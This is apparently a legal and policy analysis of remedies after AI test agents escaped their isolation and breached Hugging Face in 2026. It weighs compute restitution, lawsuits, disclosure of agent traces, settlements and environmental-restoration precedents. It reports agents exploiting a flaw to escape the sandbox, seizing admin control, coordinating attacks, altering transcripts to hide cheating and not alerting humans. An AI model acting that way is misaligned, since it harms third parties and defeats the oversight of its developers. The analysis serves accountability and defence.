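A cash fund would still need trustees who could judge security proposals, and it could not buy agent traces or restricted models from a developer that refused to provide them. Someone would also have to make the developer pay. But a cash fund could also help many defenders, so the need to help them is not a reason to prefer compute.

The choice between a cash fund and compute depends largely on whether the stated amount or the developer's cost is fixed. In the earlier illustration, compute with a list price of $100 million cost OpenAI $40 million and was worth $70 million to defenders. If a court has set the payment at $100 million, cash is worth $30 million more to defenders and costs OpenAI the full amount. If OpenAI is bargaining freely and will give up no more than $40 million, defenders would get $40 million in cash or compute worth $70 million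 to them. OpenAI would bear the same cost either way, so the deterrent would be the same. Delangue had no court order and did not want to sue, so asking for compute made more sense for him than ordering it would for a judge.

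## The case for court orders and disclosure first

Some of OpenAI's critics care less about payment, in cash or compute, than about getting a court to stop the conduct and OpenAI to reveal what happened. A payment for one accident does little to prevent another if the developer keeps testing its models in the same way. Choosing the right help for defenders is also hard before anyone outside the company knows how the agents got in.

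### The LASST lawsuit

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Constantin cites a CNBC report that nobody appears to have publicly sued an AI developer before over damage done by its rogue AI. Hugging Face has not joined the suit.

LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law, and it cites a newer state law, AB 316, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm on its own. According to LASST's complaint, which Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes at length, the agents were supposed to have no internet access, only an internal copy of a software tool called Artifactory. They used a flaw in that copy to reach the internet by 26 May and took administrator control of the copy on 26 June. OpenAI took it offline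 on 5 July but restarted the tests two days later, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

These dates matter because LASST has to show knowledge. It alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding the truth. The restart seems to be LASST's best evidence, since it suggests that staff knew something had gone wrong and carried on. But OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents until 20 July, and staff could have known that agents had misused an internal tool without knowing that they would attack another company.

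LASST wants an injunction that would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorization, including through agents that OpenAI develops or uses. It also wants the court to ban unfair business practices that threaten the public with serious harm, and to make OpenAI pay LASST's attorneys' fees.

LASST asks for no damages and probably could not get them, because it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs obtain injunctions and the return of money or property, but not damages. Its losses are also small. To show that the breach injured it, LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public. Hugging Face suffered much more but has not acted. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that there are "structural reasons" for this. He may have meant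 that Nvidia, Hugging Face's prospective owner, sells chips to OpenAI.

Whitmer told Lotz that an injunction would give OpenAI and the rest of the industry an incentive to change how they develop AI. The proposed wording may be too weak to do that. It largely repeats what the law already requires, so its main effect would be to let the court punish a violation as contempt. If OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing in July, the same thing could happen again without violating the order. An order to run specific monitoring tools during every hacking test would be easier to enforce, but a judge would have to choose the tools and update the list as models changed.

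On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a much broader order, which would stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. He made the request in a lawsuit that Florida had brought before the breach. The order would do more to prevent another accident than LASST's injunction would, but it would also stop a lot of harmless work.

OpenAI called LASST's suit "completely without merit" and said it had already taken several steps in response to the breach. LASST's complaint says the agents will probably break out again unless the court intervenes, and lists other intrusions that became public after July. These include a May attack on RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language, and access to an Australian Medicare portal in June. They show that the July breach was not isolated, but because both happened before OpenAI's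 reforms, they don't show that the reforms have failed. News outlets do not appear to have reported any ruling by early December.

LASST accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" and points to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology companies urged organizations to make cyber defense an immediate priority. In LASST's view, OpenAI creates a danger and then tells everyone else to spend money on protection. This argument also applies to compute restitution, because a $100 million compute grant would shift some of that cost back to OpenAI but still leave defenders to do the work.

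### Deleting the model

A court or regulator could also go beyond restricting a developer's conduct and order the developer to delete a model it built or used illegally, a remedy called algorithmic disgorgement. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, which had to delete the Facebook data it had collected deceptively and any algorithms derived from that data. Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, counts at least nine more FTC settlements with such terms and finds that state attorneys general and private plaintiffs have begun to seek this remedy too.

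Lee distinguishes two versions of the remedy. Data-based disgorgement applies when a company collected its training data illegally, and follows the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Use-based disgorgement applies when a model causes harm, even if the company built it lawfully, and resembles a product recall.

The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows how the remedy has spread. The commission accused Rite Aid of unfairly using an AI system obtained from another company. It ordered Rite Aid to delete the data involved and any models derived from that data. As Lee points out, those models may be different from the one Rite Aid had used unfairly.

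Lee thinks algorithmic disgorgement is often a poor remedy because many companies contribute to an AI system and many others depend on it. Deleting one model can therefore burden innocent businesses while having little effect on the wrongdoer. Lee recommends asking whether a remedy responds to the harm and how it affects everyone else in the supply chain.

By those tests, deletion would be a bad response to the July breach. OpenAI had trained the models before they attacked Hugging Face, so they were not the product of the stolen data. The data-based version would apply only if OpenAI had later trained a model on the files the agents took. The use-based version could cover both GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased research model. Deleting Sol would deprive innocent customers of a product. Deleting the research model would affect few outsiders, but OpenAI could train a similar one, and investigators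 would lose the chance to rerun the original. Neither deletion would improve the isolation of OpenAI's tests.

Algorithmic disgorgement removes capability from the wrongdoer by deleting a model, which protects only against that developer's use of that model. Compute restitution gives defenders more compute, which could protect against any attacker, including criminals who use open-weight models, if defenders can turn it into fixes. But it does little to address the cause of the accident, since OpenAI could provide all the compute it owes and continue to run badly isolated tests.

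Compute restitution can also take a little capability from the wrongdoer, but only if the wrongdoer has no spare chips.

### Agent traces as a remedy

Disclosure can help people whom neither an injunction nor a payment would reach. Once a developer releases its agent traces, any number of defenders can use them at little extra cost, whereas only one defender can use a given chip-hour.

Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers, but it could not see why they did it or what they had done earlier. The traces filled some of those gaps. METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages through a file-sharing system that they had turned into a message board. Forlini reports several findings that other people could act on:

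- One agent found Hugging Face credentials and designed a malicious dataset that made the server share unrelated files. Hundreds of others were using the method within hours. Any platform that accepts uploads from strangers can test itself against this attack.
- The hardest 22% of the test's tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that agents behaved worst when they had a possibly impossible task and a lot of time and computing budget, so developers can watch such tests more closely.
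- The agents altered transcripts of their earlier activity to hide what looked like cheating. Investigators therefore need to compare traces with other records, including the victim's logs.

Bot Mutiny adds that, according to METR, some agents' reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", yet the agents did not try to tell a human. A monitor that read this reasoning in real time might have caught the conduct. According to OpenAI's report, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator access across several clusters of machines. A security team that read its alerts the next working day would be too late.

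Most of these lessons help developers contain their agents. The main lessons for companies like Hugging Face concern the malicious dataset and the speed of the attack. Hugging Face had already published much of what it knew about how the attack worked, and by the end of August there were four main public accounts of the attack.

| Account | What it added | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's post-mortem, 29 July | Lines of code and evidence from its own systems | The agents' reasoning and their earlier activity at OpenAI |
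| OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, 5 August | The message board, with examples of messages | A full account of the attack |
| OpenAI's technical report, 26 August | Events from May until after the attack, with a timeline | Code, real agent messages and the prompt |
| METR and Redwood's analysis, 26 August | The agents' cooperation and motives | Events outside 7 to 13 July |

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study the week beginning on the day it restarted its tests. That excluded the previous six weeks, when the agents first reached the internet and then took control of Artifactory. OpenAI described those six weeks in its own report, but no independent group had checked its account against the traces. They are also the most relevant weeks for judging whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests sooner.

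There are good reasons not to publish everything. A complete trace of a successful attack shows others how to repeat it, and may contain working credentials or point to flaws that the victim has not fixed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) withholds many details and the names of the affected organizations, some of which are US government agencies, partly to avoid exposing their vulnerabilities and partly at their request. A victim might reasonably object if a remedy meant to help it revealed how to break into its systems.

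TechSpot noted the risk of showing rivals how OpenAI's models behave under looser safeguards. Full traces would also expose the models' raw reasoning, which a competitor might use to train its own models. That is a reason to withhold some of the reasoning, but hardly the prompt. Forlini reports that the test, ExploitGym, comes with a few standard prompt templates that companies can use or adapt, so publishing OpenAI's version would probably reveal little.

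A developer could deal with most of these problems by releasing the traces in stages. Independent investigators would receive everything at once, victims the parts that concerned their own systems, and the public an edited version after the victims had fixed the flaws. OpenAI did something like this, but it chose the investigators and the dates they could examine. A court order or settlement could let someone else make those choices.

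State officials are already trying to compel disclosure. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. Alabama, a member of the coalition, then subpoenaed documents that would show whether OpenAI's safety controls violated the state's consumer protection laws, according to MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026). Delangue wanted researchers to have the records, but a subpoena delivers them to government lawyers, who may keep them confidential.

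The best evidence that disclosure works is that OpenAI's disclosure helped victims of another developer, Anthropic. It prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs, and the review uncovered three intrusions. Two of the three affected organizations did not know until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026).

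### Whether the breach was an ordinary mistake

Knowing what happened also matters to the dispute over human error. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the incident more of a containment story than an attacker story, and argued that the security basics of the past three decades still decide the outcome. If he is right, the remedy is better isolation at OpenAI rather than an industry fund.

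OpenAI had monitoring tools it did not use, and it restarted the tests after the agents had compromised Artifactory. Both facts support McKerchar's view. But the agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, which is harder to prevent than a wrong setting. Human error also does not explain why the agents attacked, though it gave them the opportunity.

Those who see a shared problem can point to the incidents at Anthropic. The incidents involved three different models, and the earliest dates from April, three months before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, its testing partner, they did have access, and they treated real companies as part of the exercise. CPO Magazine reports that all the models eventually realized something was wrong, but that at least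 one continued its attack.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern, though they show that the risk is real. It also counted only six affected runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. But developers run so many tests that even this low rate produces victims.

More cases have since come to light. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible examples of problematic behavior by agents, although it is unclear how many involved a break-in. In October, Anthropic described further cases from its tests and internal use. In some, its model Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier intrusions and says they had minimal real-world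 impact. Still, the cases suggest that better isolation of hacking tests would not solve the whole problem, because some of the behavior occurred in ordinary use.

The problem therefore does seem to be shared, but that doesn't mean the remedy has to be giving compute to defenders. Leaving internet access on by accident is a more ordinary mistake than anything that happened at OpenAI. If several developers make such mistakes, they need common rules for testing and a duty to report accidents. Irregular itself called for closer cooperation across the AI industry, according to PBS News.

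The organizations that Anthropic's models entered needed better defenses, but fairly simple ones. The models got in through weak passwords and services that required no login. An engineer could fix those problems in an afternoon without an advanced model. The attack on Hugging Face is a better argument for compute restitution, because finding previously unknown flaws before an attacker does can take a lot of compute.

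## What courts and regulators can order or agree

If OpenAI refused Delangue's request, probably no court could make it give $100 million of compute to the Hugging Face community. A civil court would award money. A criminal court could order restitution in kind, but only after a conviction and only up to the victims' losses. Most other ways of getting the compute require OpenAI to agree to the terms, though a lawsuit or an investigation can give it a reason to do so.

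### A civil suit

Hugging Face's most obvious federal claim falls under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. Section 1030(g) of title 18 of the U.S. Code lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue for compensatory damages and "injunctive relief or other equitable relief". Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an attack, assessing the damage and restoring systems, plus revenue lost while service was down. A victim that lost at least $5,000 within a year can sue, but it can recover only economic damages if that loss is its only ground. It must sue within two years of the attack or of discovering the damage, which gives Hugging Face until about July 2028.

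Courts normally grant equitable relief, meaning orders other than damages, only where money would be inadequate. Compute restitution would be hard to justify on that basis, because victims could use damages to buy compute from cloud companies. An order to supply compute to people who lost nothing in the breach would be even harder to justify.

Hugging Face would also have to prove intent, because obtaining information from a computer violates the act only if someone intentionally accessed the computer without authorization. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, suggests relying on a provision about reckless damage. It argues that a developer may be reckless if it turns off the safeguards on a capable hacking model and leaves the model any connection to outside networks. But the access still has to be intentional under that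 provision, which applies recklessness only to the damage.

Their two precedents do not close this gap. In one, Porsche sent cars a software update that caused unintended damage. In the other, a programmer named Morris released a self-copying program that spread through university, government and military computers. Both defendants meant to reach other people's machines, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its agents off the internet. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

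The CFAA also bars claims for negligent software design, and OpenAI could argue that a leaky test environment falls under that exclusion. Hugging Face could still bring an ordinary negligence claim under state law, which would not require it to prove intent.

California's anti-hacking law, section 502 of the California Penal Code (2024), is somewhat more generous to victims. It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes to be accessed", a phrase that fits a developer whose agents did the hacking. Victims have three years to sue and can recover attorneys' fees and the cost of checking whether an intruder altered their data. A court can add punitive damages for a willful violation if there is clear and convincing proof of oppression, fraud or malice. None of this provides for payment in compute.

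AB 316, which LASST cites in its suit, is now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. It bars any company that developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming the AI, but the law firm Baker Botts calls this ban narrow. OpenAI could still argue that it could not have foreseen the attack, that something else caused the loss, or that other parties shared the fault, including Hugging Face for flaws in its own systems. AB 316 also does not prove knowledge, and a state rule about defenses probably would not govern a federal CFAA claim.

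A lawsuit could still get Hugging Face something besides money. Each side has to hand over relevant documents before trial, so a judge could order OpenAI to produce agent traces it has not published. The judge would probably also order Hugging Face to keep the traces confidential, so the wider research community would not see them. Even so, a civil court is more likely to make OpenAI hand over the traces Delangue asked for than the compute.

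### A criminal sentence

Federal courts can already order a convicted defendant to make restitution in money, in kind or both under section 3664 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Procedure for issuance and enforcement of order of restitution*. In-kind restitution can mean returning property, replacing it or, "if the victim agrees", performing services for the victim or someone else. Section 3663 of the same title also lets a consenting victim name another person or organization to receive the restitution.

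These provisions come close to compute restitution. If a court convicted OpenAI, Hugging Face could agree that OpenAI should make restitution by running security tests for software maintainers or by giving them computer time. California's anti-hacking law expressly counts computer time as a service, and a federal judge might well take the same view. A probation officer would enforce the order, though few probation officers could tell whether a cloud account provided what the judge intended.

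Restitution can't exceed the victims' losses, which is a serious limit. The court orders restitution for the full amount of each victim's losses, and the government has to prove that amount. If Hugging Face had lost $10 million, the community could receive services worth $10 million, but only if Hugging Face gave up its own compensation.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Restitution in Federal Criminal Cases* (2014), courts must order restitution for crimes of violence and for property offenses under title 18, including fraud, and may order it for other title 18 offenses. The CFAA is part of title 18, so a conviction under it would make restitution possible whichever category the offense falls into.

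A conviction would be hard to get. Prosecutors would face the same questions of intent as a civil plaintiff and would have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. A company is generally liable for its agents' crimes, but the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025) defines an agent as an individual with authority to act for the organization, which seems to exclude AI agents. Prosecutors would therefore need to find an employee or officer with the required state of mind.

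The commission's guidelines also describe orders that could go beyond the victim's losses. A judge can require a company, as a condition of probation, to reduce the risk that its offense will cause future harm. If the judge can reasonably estimate that harm, the company may have to create a trust fund to address it. Such a fund could help platforms whose credentials the agents had exposed, but it could not support defense against AI attackers in general, because most of their attacks would have nothing to do with OpenAI's offense.

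A judge can also order a company to perform community service. The U.S. Sentencing Commission regards this as an indirect way of making the company pay and generally prefers a direct payment. It makes an exception for a company whose "knowledge, facilities, or skills" uniquely qualify it to repair the damage. OpenAI's knowledge of what its agents did would meet that test more easily than its compute would.

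If OpenAI were convicted under the CFAA, it would forfeit its interest in any personal property it used to commit the offense. That might include the servers that ran the agents, if OpenAI owned them. Any forfeited servers would go to the US government, not to defenders.

Prosecutions of companies are rare. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Organizations Section* counts 110 organizational cases in fiscal year 2025, across all types of crime. In June 2026, President Trump directed the attorney general to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers, as Cohen and colleagues report. No prosecutor appears to have charged OpenAI.

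### Why a consent decree can go further than a verdict

The parties to a lawsuit can agree to terms that a judge could not impose on them. The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Firefighters v. Cleveland* (1986). An organization of black and Hispanic firefighters had sued Cleveland over discrimination in promotions. The city had spent eight years losing similar cases, so it negotiated a consent decree that set aside promotions for minority firefighters, whether or not they had personally suffered discrimination. The firefighters' union objected that civil rights law would not have let a court order this after a trial. The Court held, six to three, that the decree could stand even if that was true, because the city's obligations came from its own agreement.

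Compute for the Hugging Face community raises the same issue, since most of the recipients would not be victims of the breach. Hugging Face could sue, and OpenAI could agree to supply the compute in return for an end to the case. Justice Brennan's opinion for the court sets conditions for such a decree:

- It must resolve a dispute that the court has jurisdiction to hear.
- Its terms must fall within the general scope of the complaint.
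- It must further the objectives of the law behind the complaint, and the parties cannot agree to break that law.
- It cannot impose duties on anyone who has not consented, or dispose of other people's claims.

In a CFAA case, compute for defense against intrusions would probably meet these conditions, while compute for general AI research might not. The decree could not force a cloud company to provide the chips, and the owners of the other accounts that OpenAI's agents entered could still sue.

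A decree has practical advantages over a private contract, because the court can interpret its terms for years and punish a breach as contempt. Court supervision would be useful for a compute grant, since the parties are likely to disagree later about prices, eligible models and acceptable uses. However, a judge has less freedom to change a decree over one party's objection than the parties had when writing it, so the parties should agree in advance what happens if the price of compute falls.

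### Settlements that required security spending

Several companies have agreed to spend money on security after large data breaches. The three settlements below involved the credit bureau Equifax and the phone company T-Mobile.

| Settlement | Payments to victims or governments | Required security spending |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax, 2019 | At least $575 million | $1 billion over five years |
| T-Mobile, 2022 | $350 million | $150 million over 2022 and 2023 |
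| T-Mobile, 2024 | $15.75 million | $15.75 million over two years |

In all three cases, the company spent the money on its own defenses, so these cases are precedents for making OpenAI improve its test environments but only weak precedents for making it equip other people.

The Equifax settlement followed a 2017 breach that exposed the data of about 147 million people. When Equifax announced the deal in July 2019, its chief executive, Mark Begor, referred to a $1.25 billion technology and security program already under way. The $1 billion in the settlement may therefore have had little additionality, the extent to which a promised contribution exceeds what the payer would have done anyway. The settlement did make the spending enforceable, which would matter if a later management wanted to cut the budget.

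T-Mobile's 2022 settlement dealt with additionality more directly, because the company promised "incremental" spending. Checking that promise requires a credible estimate of what T-Mobile would otherwise have spent, which T-Mobile itself is best placed to produce. In January 2023, halfway through the spending period, the company disclosed that an intruder had been taking data from about 37 million customer accounts since November. One breach does not show that the money was wasted, since new defenses take time to build and nobody can count the attacks they prevented.

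The 2024 settlement was a consent decree with the Federal Communications Commission, which had investigated the 2021 breach that led to the earlier settlement, along with several later breaches. This time T-Mobile also had to take specific steps, including stronger login checks, dividing its network into separate zones and regular reports from its security chief to the board. An outside assessor can verify these steps more easily than whether the company would have spent the money anyway. The sum was tiny for a company with annual revenue of about $80 billion. There seems to be no good estimate of how much any of the three settlements reduced later breaches.

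### The federal policy against payments to third parties

The Department of Justice's *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Third-Party Settlements* (2025) restricts settlements with the US government but not private ones. In it, Attorney General Pam Bondi told the department's lawyers not to use settlements to require payments to non-governmental third parties, "except in limited circumstances". The memo covers civil settlements, plea agreements and agreements not to prosecute. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a conservative legal group, describes the third parties it targets as organizations that were "neither victims nor parties to the lawsuits".

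A community compute fund run by a nonprofit would be such a third party. Providing compute instead of cash probably would not avoid the policy, since the Department of Justice's earlier rules covered third-party payments made "in cash or in kind". Those rules exempted payments that directly remedied the harm. OpenAI and the government could argue that a similar exception covers a compute fund, but they would have to explain how helping unrelated parties repaired the breach at Hugging Face.

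The policy has changed with the administration. The Department of Justice revoked a formal ban in 2022 and reaffirmed that decision in a final rule in December 2024, less than two months before Bondi's memo. The memo appears to remain in force, but it is an internal instruction. Even the Justice Manual, the department's main handbook, does not have the force of law (*The Erosion of DOJ Settlement Norms and Implications for Environmental Law*, 2026). A future attorney general could quickly withdraw the memo, and the present one could make an exception.

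Congress could make the ban harder to reverse. The Stop Settlement Slush Funds Act of 2026, a House bill, would prohibit most payments to private third parties in federal settlements, with an exception for restitution (congress.wiki, 2026). Its sponsor introduced it in February 2026, and it does not seem to have advanced since.

Under the memo, the government could still request compute for Hugging Face itself, as the victim. Compute for city-owned water utilities also seems permissible, because the memo concerns non-governmental recipients. The memo does not limit what a judge can order after a trial, and it does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

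### What regulators can demand

The FTC has limited power to make a company pay for a first offense. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision the FTC had long used to recover money for consumers authorizes only injunctions. The FTC can still seek compensation by a slower route. It usually has to win an administrative order first, then prove in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It can also seek penalties from a company that violates an existing order, as it did with Facebook.

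In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC was investigating both companies for possible consumer protection violations. It had reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. In a settlement with OpenAI, the FTC could ask for almost anything related to the alleged violations. But its consent orders usually regulate a company's own conduct, so an order would be more likely to require better isolation and outside audits than compute for defenders.

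State attorneys general have more freedom. The 15 who wrote to OpenAI in August, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, said the company might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws (MLex, 2026). Alabama's Steve Marshall accused it of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A state could agree to drop such claims in return for compute, testers or training for its hospitals and utilities, if its own rules on settlement money allowed it. The benefits would probably be limited to that state.

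The newer state laws on advanced AI give regulators much less to bargain with. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report critical safety incidents. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubt that the July breach was reportable. Three of the four types of reportable incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to escape control and does so in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

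Arnold and Llerena wrote soon after the breach, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The later finding that agents altered transcripts makes deception easier to show, but the increased risk of catastrophe is still debatable. Even when the laws apply, they require little more than the date and a short summary.

The White House's October order on helping affected organizations comes closer to a duty to compensate in kind. It would have covered Hugging Face, but not the other defenders Delangue wanted to equip.

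Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission something like a consent decree. The Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk or to withdraw the model. It can first open a "structured dialogue". If the developer of one of the most powerful models then offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that ignore its requests up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

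OpenAI could offer compute for European defenders as one of these commitments. It would have to present the compute as a way to reduce the risk from its models, not as compensation, and the Commission might reasonably prefer better containment. The act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it might not cover the unreleased model that did most of the hacking.

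### Mediation and private agreement

OpenAI and Hugging Face could also make a deal without a court or a regulator. *AI-on-AI Incidents*, an article from the private mediation and arbitration company JAMS, proposes mediation when one organization's AI harms another's systems. Neutral technical experts would meet jointly with both sides to establish a shared account of the incident without putting trade secrets on the public record. The two sides would then negotiate binding commitments on how the developer tests its models and when it must notify others.

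The proposal also includes giving legitimate defenders access during an attack to capable AI tools without the usual commercial safety filters. Hugging Face lacked such access in July. The proposal doesn't mention compute, but the two companies could add it to an agreement, and a neutral expert could help them value it.

JAMS has an obvious interest in promoting mediation, though the article states its limits. Mediation cannot replace a forensic investigation, mandatory reports to regulators or the rights of people who did not take part. It can also let two companies settle privately without anyone else learning from the incident. That would defeat much of Delangue's purpose, so a mediated deal would need to require the companies to publish the shared account.

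Enforcement is another weakness. If OpenAI broke a private contract to supply compute, a court would probably award Hugging Face the cost of buying it elsewhere. Hugging Face might be content with that, but if the compute was for other people, Hugging Face could have trouble showing that it had lost anything itself. The contract could solve this by requiring OpenAI to pay a set sum to a named fund if it failed to deliver.

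### Which routes are most feasible

The table ranks the routes by how likely they are to deliver compute to defenders beyond Hugging Face.

| Rank | Route | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private agreement, with or without a mediator | OpenAI's consent | Nothing forces OpenAI to negotiate |
| 2 | Consent decree between the companies | A lawsuit and OpenAI's consent | Hugging Face does not want to sue |
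| 3 | Settlement with state attorneys general | Plausible state claims and OpenAI's consent | Compute mainly for each state's own institutions |
| 4 | FTC consent order or EU commitments | An investigation and OpenAI's consent | Both focus on the developer's own conduct |
| 5 | Settlement with the Justice Department | A federal case and OpenAI's consent | The 2025 memo opposes a community fund |
| 6 | Criminal sentence | A conviction and, for restitution in services, the victim's consent | Intent is hard to prove, and losses cap restitution |
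| 7 | Civil judgment after a trial | Proof of a violation and of losses | The court would award money |

The first two routes work best together. OpenAI has little reason to sign a private agreement if it expects no lawsuit, and Delangue reduced the pressure to sign by saying publicly that he did not want a lawsuit. Hugging Face could restore some of that pressure without going to trial by preparing a complaint and offering to file it together with an agreed decree.

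## What environmental restoration shows about repair in kind

For more than 40 years, US environmental law has governed how companies repair damage to things that have no reliable price. Under the Superfund law of 1980 (CERCLA) and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a company that spills toxic waste or oil owes damages for harm to natural resources, such as marshes, fish and birds, on top of cleanup costs. Public trustees, who represent federal agencies, states and Indian tribes, assess the harm, claim the damages and choose the restoration projects. They can spend the damages only on restoring or replacing what the spill harmed, or on acquiring its equivalent.

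Environmental restoration combines payment in money with payment in kind. The polluter may do the restoration itself, but often it pays cash. Either way, the trustees base the amount owed on the repairs the resource needs, and the public receives those repairs instead of money.

The system covers only resources that a government owns, manages or otherwise controls. Congress left out purely private property, whose owners have to bring their own claims. In the Hugging Face breach, the company's servers correspond to private property. The closest equivalent to a public resource is the security of shared software and services, which Delangue's request for community compute was meant to improve.

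### Why restoration cost replaced market value

In 1986, the Interior Department issued a rule that limited natural resource damages to the cost of restoration or the value of the uses people had lost, whichever was less. The rule generally measured the value of those uses by market prices. Ten states and three environmental groups challenged it. In 1989, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down both the limit and the reliance on market prices in *Ohio v. Department of the Interior*.

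The department had argued that its rule was efficient, since nobody would spend $8,000 repairing a crashed car when they could buy a similar undamaged one for $5,000. But the court noted that the rule would value a dead fur seal at about $15, the market price of its pelt, and that no trustee could buy a replacement seal for that. The entrance fee to a national park is also a poor measure of the park's worth, since the government keeps fees low to encourage visits. The department had also largely excluded the value people place on resources they may never use, and the court told it to reconsider.

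The judges relied mainly on the text of CERCLA. Congress had reserved damages for restoration, which would make little sense if the damages were usually too small to pay for it. CERCLA also let federal trustees settle a case only if the polluter agreed to protect and restore the resource. Under the department's rule, a polluter could often have paid less by losing at trial than by settling.

The court allowed the department to make exceptions to restoration when it is infeasible or its cost is grossly disproportionate to the value of the resource, and left the department to decide where to draw that line.

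Part of this reasoning applies to AI incidents. The test data that OpenAI's agents copied may have had almost no market value, while finding and fixing the weaknesses the agents used cost much more. *Ohio* supports basing the payment on the cost of those repairs. It doesn't support paying in compute, because compute, unlike wildlife, can be bought at a known price.

### How trustees calculate the size of a project

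Restoring a damaged marsh doesn't compensate the public for the years before it recovers, so trustees can also require the polluter to create or improve habitat elsewhere. ERDC, the US Army's engineering research center, noted that earlier estimates of how much habitat to require often rested on value judgments and varied widely.

*Habitat Equivalency Analysis* (1995), an overview from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), describes a more systematic method. Trustees estimate the services that the injured habitat failed to provide, such as food and shelter for fish, and then calculate how large a project must be to provide the same amount. *Scaling Compensatory Restoration*, a presentation from NOAA's Office of Response and Restoration, attributes the method to the high cost of valuing these services in money. Trustees avoid that cost by assuming that an acre of similar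 habitat has the same value per year wherever it is.

The calculation has four steps:

1. For each year after the spill, estimate the share of its normal services that an injured acre fails to provide. Call this L<sub>t</sub> for year t.
2. For each year, estimate the additional services that an acre of the project provides, as a share of the same normal level. Call this G<sub>t</sub>.
3. Discount each figure by dividing it by (1 + r)<sup>t</sup>, where r is the annual discount rate, because people generally prefer to have services sooner.
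4. Choose a project large enough for its total discounted gains to equal the total discounted losses.

If A<sub>I</sub> is the injured area, the required area of the project, A<sub>P</sub>, is

A<sub>P</sub> = A<sub>I</sub> × (V<sub>I</sub> / V<sub>P</sub>) × [Σ L<sub>t</sub> / (1 + r)<sup>t</sup>] / [Σ G<sub>t</sub> / (1 + r)<sup>t</sup>]

V<sub>I</sub> is the value of one year of full services from an acre of the injured habitat, and V<sub>P</sub> is the corresponding value for the project habitat. If the habitats are equivalent, V<sub>I</sub> / V<sub>P</sub> is 1 and can be omitted. The unit is the discounted service-acre-year, which is one acre's full services for one year, discounted to a common date.

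Suppose oil kills 100 acres of marsh, which recovers fully by the third year. The polluter builds a new marsh that begins to provide services in year 3, reaches 75% of the normal level in year 5, and lasts through year 14. The discount rate is 3%.

| Year | Loss per injured acre | Gain per project acre | Discount factor | Discounted loss | Discounted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
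| 1 | 60% | 0 | 0.971 | 0.583 | 0 |
| 2 | 30% | 0 | 0.943 | 0.283 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 25% | 0.915 | 0 | 0.229 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 0.888 | 0 | 0.444 |
| 5 to 14 | 0 | 75% each year | 7.579 in total | 0 | 5.684 |
| Total | | | | 1.865 | 6.357 |

The 100 injured acres lost 186.5 discounted service-acre-years. Each acre of new marsh provides 6.357, so the polluter has to build 186.5 / 6.357, or about 29 acres.

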